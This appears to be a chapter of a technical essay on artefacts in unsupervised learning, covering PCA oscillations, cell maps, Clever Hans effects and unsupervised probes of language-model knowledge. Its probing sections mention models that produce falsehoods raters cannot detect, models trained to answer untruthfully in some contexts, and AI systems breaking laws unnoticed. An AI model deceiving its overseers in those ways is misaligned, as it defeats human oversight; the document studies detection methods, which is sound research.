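Suppose a recording has eight time steps arranged in a circle, and each value is the sum of two neighbouring random draws, divided by √2. Every value has variance 1, a correlation of 0.5 with the value on either side, and no correlation with the others. The recording's component along a wave that completes j cycles has variance 1 + cos(2πj/8). The overall level (j = 0) accounts for 25% of the total variance, and the sine and cosine versions of the slowest wave (j = 1) together account for another 43%. Three numbers therefore capture about two-thirds of the variance of the eight values, although nothing in the source oscillates.

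Collecting more recordings makes the waves cleaner, so they are not a chance pattern. The compression is also real, because slow waves describe anything smooth efficiently, which is why JPEG image files use them. But it is spurious to conclude from the waves that some part of the brain, or of whatever produced the recordings, is oscillating.

Small errors in timing have a similar effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), each with its own strength a_i. One component would describe them perfectly. But researchers often pool neurons from different sessions, in which the responses start slightly earlier or later, so neuron i has a small time shift τ_i. Its response is then approximately

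a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t).

The second term adds a component with the shape of the signal's slope, which rises above zero and then falls below it. Larger shifts add another component that resembles the slope of that slope. If the spread of the shifts is a quarter of the bell's width, the second component has about 3% as much variance as the first. The paper found components of these shapes in recordings from a working memory task and concluded that they were likely artefacts.

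### Curves in plots of training

The same mathematics affects research on neural networks. Researchers sometimes study how a network changes during training by applying PCA to its parameters at successive steps and plotting the path along the first two components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what this plot looks like for a random walk, in which every step goes in a random direction. For a long walk in many dimensions, most of the variance falls on the first few components, and the plotted path is a Lissajous curve, the smooth looping path of a point that oscillates at different rates in two directions. The first component accounts for about 61% of the variance and the second for about 15%.

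We should therefore expect a smooth curve with one dominant component from a network whose parameters change at random. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared their results with a linear image classifier and with ResNet-50, a much larger network trained on the ImageNet photographs. The distribution of variances resembled that of a random walk with drift. The shape of the plot is therefore poor evidence about how the network reached its final parameters, though this doesn't mean that training is random, since a trained network improves.

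Some later studies take this into account. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns that turning points in such a plot may be Lissajous artefacts, and treats the trend in its own plot as meaningful only because the networks' errors on unfamiliar inputs follow the same trend. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), which studies how far text can be compressed for a language model, compares each optimisation path with a random walk made by shuffling the path's step sizes and giving the steps random directions. It counts how many components each needs to reach 99% of its variance. For small models, it concludes that the random walk could explain much of the apparent simplicity. At the largest scale, the paths showed ordered structure that the random walk lacks.

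PCA plots of cells can bend in the same way. Suppose cells develop gradually from one state to another, and each cell resembles only those at a similar stage. If t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, the first component is roughly cos(πt) and the second is roughly cos(2πt). Since cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola, so a single progression looks like an arch. *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data* found such wave-shaped components in both simulated data and gene activity from human embryonic cells. A reader could easily mistake the single progression for two biological factors or the beginnings of a cycle.

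Some waves in PCA plots reflect real structure. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) studies a network trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei. When it applied PCA to the network's vectors for the number of protons, the first two components separated even numbers from odd ones and also showed periodic structure. To address the concern that this is an artefact, the paper points out that phantom oscillations can be recognised because each component has a single frequency and the slowest waves explain the most variance. This argument is particularly good for the even-odd split, because a pattern that alternates with every step is the fastest possible wave, and smooth noise gives that wave the least variance, or none in the eight-step example.

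More flexible methods don't remove the general problem. Dyer and Kording show three datasets with identical principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and points that outline a dinosaur. Other methods can distinguish these, but they have artefacts of their own. For example, one variant of PCA designed to detect rotation in brain activity has found rotation where there was none.

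### The elephant in the cell map

Biologists often draw single-cell data as flat maps with t-SNE or UMAP, which are designed to keep similar cells close together. t-SNE converts the distances between points into neighbour probabilities, which are higher for closer points, then arranges the map so that its probabilities match those in the data. Its loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the extra bits needed to encode neighbours drawn from the data's probabilities with a code based on the map's. Two cells that are far apart in the data have a neighbour probability of almost zero, so the loss hardly changes whether the map puts them fairly far apart or very far apart. When t-SNE is set to give each point only a few neighbours, it can also show clumps in a featureless cloud of points.

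Researchers dispute how much this matters. In 2023 Tara Chari and Lior Pachter argued that such maps distort single-cell data so badly that they hinder exploration. As a demonstration, they trained a network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant. On their measures of distances within and between cell types, the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP.

Jan Lause, Philipp Berens and Dmitry Kobak replied in 2024 that these measures were inadequate. They agreed that the maps do not preserve distances, but found that t-SNE and UMAP did far better than the elephant at keeping neighbouring cells as neighbours and cells of the same type together. The reply is a convincing defence of the maps' neighbourhoods, which the methods try to preserve, but it does not support reading the width of a gap between two islands as a measure of how different two kinds of cell are.

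### When the artefact compresses better

In the hospital version of the 20-column table, grouping by disease and grouping by scanner compressed the data equally well because each determined ten columns. Suppose instead that the scanner determines 15 columns and the disease only five. Grouping by scanner now takes six bits per record, one for the label and five for the disease columns, while grouping by disease takes 16. Over 1,000 records, grouping by the artefact saves 10,000 bits compared with grouping by disease. A pattern shortens the description more when it accounts for more of the data, and a scanner's settings may affect far more pixels than a small lesion does.

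The inequality does not help here, because the scanner's effect is part of the true distribution and will appear in every new record from that hospital. A user could collect a million scans, count every bit of the model in the compressed length, test the model on new data, and still learn a representation of scanners.

Researchers call it a Clever Hans effect when a correct answer rests on the wrong features. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended gestures from the people around him. Most early studies of the effect in machine learning examined supervised systems. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) looked for it in models that learn what normal examples look like and flag unusual ones. They tested three kinds of model on altered handwritten digits and on photographs of manufactured products,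 for which the exact location of each defect was known. Their Clever Hans score was the model's detection accuracy minus the overlap between the true defect and the pixels the model relied on, both out of 100.

The scores were often high. One model, which measures distances between features from a pretrained network, detected defective toothbrushes with an accuracy of 96.4, but its Clever Hans score was 76.0, so the overlap with the real defects was only about 20. An autoencoder, which compresses images and flags whatever it reconstructs badly, recognised bottles with a large contamination in the middle mainly from fine details at the edge. It could reconstruct the contamination more easily than some normal parts of the bottle. A third model responded more to the ordinary stripes in wood than to the holes that made the wood defective. In images with many pixels, all the distances this model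 measures become similar, so in effect it compares each image with the average image, and the stripes differ from the average everywhere.

These failures are closer to method artefacts than to dataset artefacts, and Kauffmann and colleagues traced them to the structure of the models. Since each type of model had different weaknesses, they combined several and found that the combination did better than the individual models.

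### Logos, labels and people holding fish

In a later, larger study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined image models that other developers use as a basis for their own systems. A flaw in such a model can spread to every system built on it. The figures here come from the preprint. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work, reports that *Nature Machine Intelligence* has since published the study.

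They first tested chest X-rays. To imitate the early months of the pandemic, when COVID-19 scans were scarce, they combined 2,597 scans without the disease from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 scans from a public collection on GitHub, of which 342 showed COVID-19. They converted the scans into vectors with PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions, and trained a simple classifier on the vectors. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. But it classified every NIH scan correctly and only 75.2% of the GitHub scans, and it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the GitHub scans that did not show it. The 40% is a rough estimate because the test set contained only 25 such scans.

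The researchers used a technique called BiLRP to find which image features the representation relied on. BiLRP starts with two images and the similarity of their vectors, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For each coordinate, it works backwards through the network to find how much each part of each image contributed. Multiplying the two images' contributions and adding the products over all the coordinates shows which pairs of patches made the images similar. For two scans that both showed COVID-19, the similarity came from text annotations on the images. BiLRP required no information about which collection a scan came from or what task the vectors would be used for.

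The researchers then examined three general image models. CLIP learns to match pictures from the internet with their captions. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same picture. The researchers used a linear classifier with each model to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish in ImageNet photographs. Using BiLRP, they found that CLIP represented two garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the lower left corner, whereas SimCLR and BarlowTwins relied on the trucks. For the fish, all three models responded to the people in the pictures rather than the fish.

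If these features matter, accuracy should fall once they no longer help identify the class. The researchers therefore added the logo to every truck picture. For the fish, they kept only pictures that contained people and rebalanced the classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last row shows results for a network of the same design trained with labels.

| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, only with people |
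|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The truck result is clear, because only the logo changed and only CLIP lost much accuracy. The fish result is less clear, because the supervised network also lost two points, so the pictures with people may be harder. If we subtract those two points, BarlowTwins still lost 5.5 points, but SimCLR lost only 1.6.

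### Why easy features crowd out others

SimCLR, a contrastive learning method, crops a picture in two different ways, changes the colours and blurs the crops, and then trains a network to give the two versions similar vectors and different pictures dissimilar ones. BarlowTwins is similar but uses a different method to keep the vectors from all becoming equal. According to Kauffmann and colleagues, the cropping explains the attention to people. A person in the middle of the picture usually appears in both crops, and recognising that person is enough to match the crops, so representing the fish would help little.

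Picking out the matching crop among 1,024 candidates takes at most ten bits of information. Once the easiest features supply those bits, further features cannot improve the match, even if they describe most of the picture. A network that identified pictures by their fish could do as well on this task as one that used the people, though the two representations would contain different information. Which one the network learns depends on how the crops are made and on which features are easiest to learn. Dyer and Kording likewise note that the results of contrastive learning depend on which examples the researcher treats as matching.

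Because the models relied on different artefacts, Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these effects come less from the data than from the inductive biases of the learning methods. The truck pictures support this conclusion, since all three models saw the same pictures but only CLIP relied on the logo. CLIP's reliance on logos makes sense because it was trained to match pictures with captions, and reading text helps with that. But the effect also depended on the data, since a classifier would gain nothing from using logos if they appeared equally often on every kind of truck.

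Preprocessing can also create an artefact. The researchers tested D2Neighbors, a simple anomaly detector that flags product photographs that differ from normal ones pixel by pixel. Explanation methods related to BiLRP showed that it relied partly on very fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths away such detail, the share of defective products that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Its F1 score, a combined measure of missed defects and false alarms in which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

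For both problems, the researchers proposed repairing the representation itself so that every system built on it would benefit. In CLIP, they removed the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text. This raised accuracy on the trucks with added logos from 80.5% to 85.0% without lowering it on the original pictures. In the anomaly detector, they blurred the input slightly, which raised the F1 score under the changed shrinking method from 0.80 to 0.93.

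These repairs worked because the researchers could look at the explanations and recognise that a logo is irrelevant to the type of truck. The same edit would harm a system that sorts photographs of shops, because the text on the sign may be the most useful part of the picture.

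## Can an unsupervised probe find what a language model knows?

People could judge CLIP's use of logos because they already knew what a truck looks like. A language model may contain information that its users lack, and its answers don't reliably reveal it. A network trained to imitate text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may produce falsehoods that the raters can't detect. Labels written by people would contain many of the same mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore tried to read correct answers from a model's internal activations without using labels. Their method is a useful test case because a few lines of algebra prove that different probes can get the same score, and experiments show what the probe finds as a result.

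"Knowledge" here means the information about the world in a network's weights that lets it predict successfully and consistently. Whether a network also believes anything is a separate question.

### Pairs of opposite answers

The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with yes-no questions. It turns each question q into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). The language model processes both, and CCS records the model's activations at the last token, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

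The two statements in a pair differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the first difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from the activation of each one, and do the same for the "No" statements. If the answer to about half of the questions is yes, the difference in truth remains, because each group contains about as many true statements as false ones.

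A linear probe then turns each normalised activation into a number between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b).

Here θ is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses θ and b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over the questions:

L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

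The first loss is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. A probe that gave every statement a probability of 0.5 would meet that condition, so the second loss penalises a pair unless one of its probabilities is close to 0. To answer a question, the trained probe averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and compares the result with 0.5. Training doesn't determine which side of 0.5 means yes, so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate in their evaluation. They also described a way to choose without labels.

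They hoped that few features of a language model besides truth would satisfy these conditions, and their first results were encouraging. Across five language models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' direct answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, which lowered the accuracy of one model's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe seemed to find something that the model's answers did not show.

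### Every labelling gets a perfect score

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss gives truth no advantage over any other way of labelling the questions. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and consider the probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). Its losses are

L_consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

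L_confidence = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0.

The second line holds because either h or 1 − h is 0. Neither loss can be negative, so this probe is optimal, and its answer to each question is h.

The table checks this on four questions with an arbitrary labelling.

| Question | Correct answer | h | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
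| Is grass green? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is the Moon larger than the Earth? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This probe gets two of the four questions wrong but has the same loss as a probe that answers all four correctly. There are 16 ways to label four questions, and all of them have zero loss. Only the correct labelling and its exact reverse would help someone who wanted the answers. Probes with the same loss can also contain different information, since an arbitrary labelling doesn't help anyone work out the correct one.

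Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem that covers imperfect probes. We can reverse a probe's answer to any question by subtracting each of its two probabilities from 1. Suppose p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2, which add up to 1.1. The new probabilities, 0.1 and 0.8, add up to 0.9. Both sums differ from 1 by 0.1, so the consistency loss is 0.01 in both cases, but the probe's answer changes from 0.85 to 0.15.

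The original confidence loss does change, from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this asymmetry, so they used min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}² instead, which equals 0.01 before and after the reversal.

### What a linear probe can express

The theorems set the probe's output separately for each question, but a linear probe must use the same weights for all of them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs do not show that a linear probe can express an arbitrary labelling, or that training would find it.

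Requiring a probe to be linear may rule out very few labellings of the training questions. Schouten and Bloem (2025) point out in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that researchers often have fewer examples than the activations have dimensions. With 500 pairs and 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can generally fit any labelling that contains both yeses and noes. Most of these labellings are chance patterns that wouldn't predict anything about new questions, so testing the probe on new questions would expose them.

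A probe's labelling can carry over to new questions only if the activations contain a suitable direction. Suppose every prompt ends with one of two random words, "Banana" or "Shed". The word is the same in both statements of a pair, so a probe that read only the word would give them equal probabilities and have a high loss. To get a low loss, the probe has to give a high output for "Yes" with "Banana" and for "No" with "Shed", and a low output otherwise. This is an XOR of the word and the answer, which a linear probe can't compute from the two separately. It can read the XOR only if the language model already represents it along a separate direction.

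*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) cites evidence that language models represent such combinations, even of unrelated features. Truth has the same form as the banana feature, since a statement is true when its ending matches the correct answer. If the activations contain a direction for each, which one the probe finds depends on the inductive bias of its training.

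Schouten and Bloem studied this bias by removing one loss at a time. On classifying IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, the full method was 87% accurate with Llama 2 7B. Accuracy was 81% with only the confidence loss and 60% with only the consistency loss. The confidence loss was meant to rule out the probe that always answers 0.5, but ruling out that probe in other ways did not restore the accuracy.

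Their explanation is that probabilities near 0 or 1 require θ·φ(x) to be large in magnitude. For weights of a given overall size, this is easiest along directions in which the activations vary a lot, so the confidence loss steers the probe towards prominent features. In line with this, Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS made similar predictions to PCA applied to the differences φ(x⁺) − φ(x⁻), although PCA does not require probabilities to add up to one. CCS should therefore find truth when truth is the most prominent difference within the pairs, but may otherwise find something else.

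### Bananas, sheds and Alice

To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to the prompts. They tried CCS, PCA and k-means on three language models, with 50 seeds per method. On ordinary IMDb prompts, all three methods classified the reviews well from Chinchilla 70B's activations. The researchers then added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest.

Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. PCA and k-means separated the prompts by the random word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights. A probe trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so the activations still contained the information needed to classify them.

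The random words did not always mislead the probes. When the task was to identify a text's topic, PCA and k-means still found the correct answers, while CCS sometimes found the random words instead. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was also more resistant to the distraction.

The second experiment used a distraction more likely to appear in real data than the word "banana". The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included her randomly chosen opinion that the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. With T5-FLAN-XXL, the effect was clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues note that these probes may not represent an opinion at all, and could simply be detecting whether the last word of the prompt matches the word that follows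 "Alice thinks it is".

In the third experiment, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion. The task was to choose the topic of a text from two options, and half of the texts were about companies. The prompt's worked examples showed Alice, an anti-capitalist, deliberately giving the wrong answer whenever the text was about a company. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, although they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer.

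The fourth experiment compared three prompts, without an added distraction, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One prompt was plain, another asked for literal, carefully researched answers, and the third attributed those instructions to a Professor Smith. With Chinchilla, the plain prompt gave the worst results, especially for PCA and k-means, while the other two models showed less systematic differences. Without labels, a user would have no principled way to tell which prompt best brings out the model's knowledge.

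Later replications found weaker effects. Laurito and colleagues confirmed that random words mislead the probes, but Alice's stated opinion influenced only a few of the CCS probes on Mistral 7B. They tried three models and could not reproduce the effect of her implied opinion in any of them. The size of the problem therefore depends on the model and the prompt, as expected if inductive bias determines the choice among equally good probes.

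### The model's knowledge and a speaker's beliefs

Adding conditions easily rules out random words, but a speaker's beliefs are harder to rule out. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a language model predict internet text. A coherent speaker who thinks a statement is true also thinks its negation is false, so features for such beliefs satisfy the consistency condition as well as the model's own knowledge does. Stricter logical conditions would not help if the speaker's beliefs met those too.

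Collin Burns has argued that only a few features will be this similar to truth, so researchers could list them and then pick out the one that represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many. Even with a short list, researchers would still have to choose from it, which is hardest on questions that people cannot answer themselves.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) provides some evidence that unsupervised probes can work. It describes experiments on language models trained to give untruthful answers in certain contexts. Probes from the middle layers generalised well from truthful examples to untruthful ones, whether or not they were trained with labels. So a network can retain a representation of the correct answer while it outputs something else, and a probe can sometimes find it. However, this does not show that an unsupervised probe will pick out that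 representation in a new model, where the speaker's beliefs may be more prominent.

### Removing the distraction

Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix called cluster normalisation, which changes the activations before training and keeps the CCS loss the same. It first averages the two activations in each pair. Every pair contains one true and one false statement, so truth should largely cancel out of the average, while a distracting feature shared by both statements remains. A clustering algorithm then groups the averages, and the method normalises the activations of the "Yes" and "No" statements separately within each group.

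Suppose one number in the activations is +1 for "Yes" with "Banana" and "No" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. Across all the "Yes" statements this number averages 0, so ordinary normalisation leaves it unchanged. Within the banana group it is +1 for every "Yes" statement, so subtracting the average over those statements removes it. The subtraction doesn't remove truth, because about half of the "Yes" statements in the group are true. If the answer to every banana question were yes, it would remove truth as well.

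The table shows the average accuracy with Mistral 7B on the film reviews, in per cent.

| Probe | Random words, ordinary | Random words, by cluster | Alice's opinion, ordinary | Alice's opinion, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53 | 77 | 56 | 77 |
| PCA | 51 | 81 | 68 | 69 |

Probes trained with labels reached 94% with the random words and 85% with Alice's opinion, so cluster normalisation recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four cases. It did not reduce sensitivity to prompts. On a set of true and false claims, CCS was 66% accurate with the plain prompt and 76% with Professor Smith's. With cluster normalisation, the figures were 65% and 76%. A probe trained with labels reached 81% with either prompt. Laurito and colleagues state that their method doesn't distinguish a model's knowledge from simulated knowledge.

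Schouten and Bloem replaced the CCS loss with a calculation that ranks all the directions at once. For a direction v of length 1, the score is

−2 Σ (v·φ(x⁺))(v·φ(x⁻)),

summed over the pairs. It is high when the two statements in a pair fall far apart on opposite sides of zero. The calculation has no random starting point, and it shows when several features compete. On a dataset about everyday causes and effects, two directions stood out. The first was only 53% accurate, and when the researchers read the examples with the most extreme values, they found that it separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones. The second gave the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly more than the best of 30 CCS probes. The ranking makes the ambiguity visible, but someone still has to work out what each direction means, and a direction for a speaker's beliefs could score as well as one for knowledge.

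*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) keeps the two CCS losses and adds measures of how robust the recovered knowledge is. The theorem still applies to the losses, so only the added measures could help choose among probes that tie on those losses.

### Asking which labels fit together

A different approach skips the probe and looks for a set of answers that the language model itself finds coherent. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their version internal coherence maximization (ICM). It gives a set of labels the score

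U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I.

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label yᵢ from the rest. I counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both marked correct, and α sets the balance between these two terms. Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it.

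Most arbitrary labellings no longer tie with the truth under this score. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a closely related account in which maximising coherence means minimising description length, with the pretrained model as the description language. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of 1,000 labels, they take about 152 bits to encode. Random labels that it can't predict take about 1,000 bits. What counts as simple therefore depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

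Wen and colleagues report that ICM performed as well as training on correct labels on TruthfulQA and on checking solutions to school maths problems. It also reached 80% accuracy at guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, compared with about 60% for human annotators. The researchers then designed a task that ICM should fail, in which one of two poems counted as better if it mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's concept of a good poem.

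This failure shows that ICM finds labels that are natural for the model, whether or not they are the ones a user wants. A well-represented speaker's beliefs may also be natural for the model. If the model assigned each of Alice's opinions a probability of 0.9, they would also take 152 bits, and if she never contradicted herself, the second term would not penalize them.

### Harder tests in 2026

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods on data with competing features. They didn't run ICM, but they included a method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy by repeatedly relabelling examples using the model's previous answers. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem after reading that a professor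 favoured one of them, which was picked at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy, and cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA. Changing the punctuation or tense of one solution usually had a much smaller effect.

In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly all the methods' labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exceptions combined many PCA directions into one vote, but this did not work reliably across the tests.

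The researchers also tried adding a supervised loss on easy questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, to the CCS loss on hard ones. This can rule out a banana probe, which would get the easy questions wrong, but not a probe for what educated people believe. That probe would also get the easy questions right, and it differs from a probe for what the model knows only on questions where people are mistaken. In the experiments, combining the losses sometimes helped, but not reliably.

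Other tests removed conditions the methods rely on. When all the training examples were correct solutions, CCS and PCA did significantly worse, as expected if normalisation removes truth along with the final word. Surprisingly, they did about as well as usual, or better, when all the examples were incorrect. On a mixture of maths solutions and political value judgements, the methods scored the value judgements, which have no objectively correct answers, about as confidently as the maths.

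Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in practice. They could measure the professor's influence because they had inserted his opinion themselves and knew the correct answers to the maths problems. If someone used the same methods to find out whether an AI system was breaking the law in ways that people would miss, they would have no such answers to check against.

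## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features each time?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns thousands of directions in a language model's activations, where a probe such as CCS learns only one. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from this learned set, called the dictionary. Researchers use SAEs because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. An SAE's features, each made up of one dictionary vector and its activation, are often easier to understand. One might fire on percent signs and another on adverbs such as "often". Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would list the features a model really uses. If so, two SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds should produce the same list.

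### How an SAE works

Let x be the activations at one layer of a language model, a list of 768 numbers in the case of GPT-2 Small. The SAE's encoder turns x into a much longer list f, and its decoder turns f back into an approximation of x:

f = s(W x + b)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F + c

W is a matrix of weights, b and c are constants, and d₁ to d_F are the dictionary vectors. The function s sets most entries of f to zero and leaves none negative.

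In the L1 version, s simply replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_F).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity so that few features are active at once. Training keeps every dictionary vector at length 1, because otherwise the network could shrink the penalty by halving the activations and doubling the vectors. The penalty also makes active features too weak. If only one feature is active and its correct value is a, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2.

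A TopK SAE avoids this by keeping the k largest activations and setting the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. The user chooses k, for example 64 in a dictionary of 16,384 features.

### Different dictionaries, same reconstruction

Reordering the features makes no important difference, but equally good dictionaries can also differ in more serious ways. For example, if three vectors in a plane are 120 degrees apart, every point in the plane is a sum of positive multiples of at most two of them, so an SAE with k = 2 can reconstruct the whole plane perfectly. Rotating all three vectors by 60 degrees gives a new set that works just as well. But each new vector is 60 degrees from the nearest old one, so someone who compares the two dictionaries vector by vector may conclude that they have nothing in common.

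Even a fixed dictionary can allow several codes for the same input. With features a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8), the point (2, 1) equals 2a + b and also 1.25a + 1.25c. Both codes are exact and use two features. An L1 penalty is lower for the second, whose coefficients add up to 2.5 instead of 3, but a TopK loss is the same for both.

Classical work on sparse coding established when such ties are impossible. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) apply one of its results to SAEs in *Position*. A dictionary meets the spark condition at sparsity k if no two different codes with at most k active features produce the same vector. Two such codes differ in at most 2k entries, so the condition requires every set of up to 2k dictionary vectors to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Three vectors in a plane are never linearly independent, so they fail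 the condition for k = 2.

The uniqueness theorem applies to two dictionaries of F vectors that each meet this condition and reproduce the data exactly with k active features per example. The dictionaries are identical except for the order and scale of their vectors if the data contain a suitable set of k × C(F, k)² examples, where C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from F.

So a dictionary can be unique even when it has many more vectors than the activations have dimensions. But the theorem doesn't cover SAEs as people train them. With 16 features and k = 3, the suitable set has 940,800 examples. With 16,384 features and k = 64, it has about 10^363, far more than any body of text could supply. Fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem also requires exact reconstruction, and real SAEs leave part of the activations unexplained.

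Even when there is a single best dictionary, training may miss it. The loss has many local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve, although a very different solution might be better. For example, one vector may cover two rare features while two others both represent the same common feature. Better training can remove disagreements that arise because one run found a worse solution, but not disagreements between equally good solutions.

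### Matching features between runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both SAEs and varied only the random starting weights.

To compare them, the researchers used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They matched the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors separately, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 (an angle of up to about 46 degrees) in each. That threshold is well above chance,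 since the closest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.15.

Only 42% of the features were shared between the two SAEs. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, 30% were shared. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This percentage fell slowly as they added runs, and the trend suggested that it would not reach zero.

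Some of the features found in only one run were meaningful. The researchers had a language model write an explanation of each feature and scored how well the explanation identified the text on which the feature fired. One feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, but its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10, so anyone who had trained only the other SAE would have missed it.

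The share of common features fell with larger dictionaries and larger k, and rose with longer training. L1 SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. This may partly explain why earlier studies of smaller L1 SAEs on GPT-2 found more than 90% of features in common.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Checking whether two runs share a feature gives little information about how often it would turn up in further runs. To estimate that frequency, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They took one SAE as a reference and, for each of its features, counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's decoder vector.

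On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The remaining 38% or so were spread across the range in between. These results look better than those for Pythia partly because the model was different, the dictionary was half the size and only the decoder vectors had to match.

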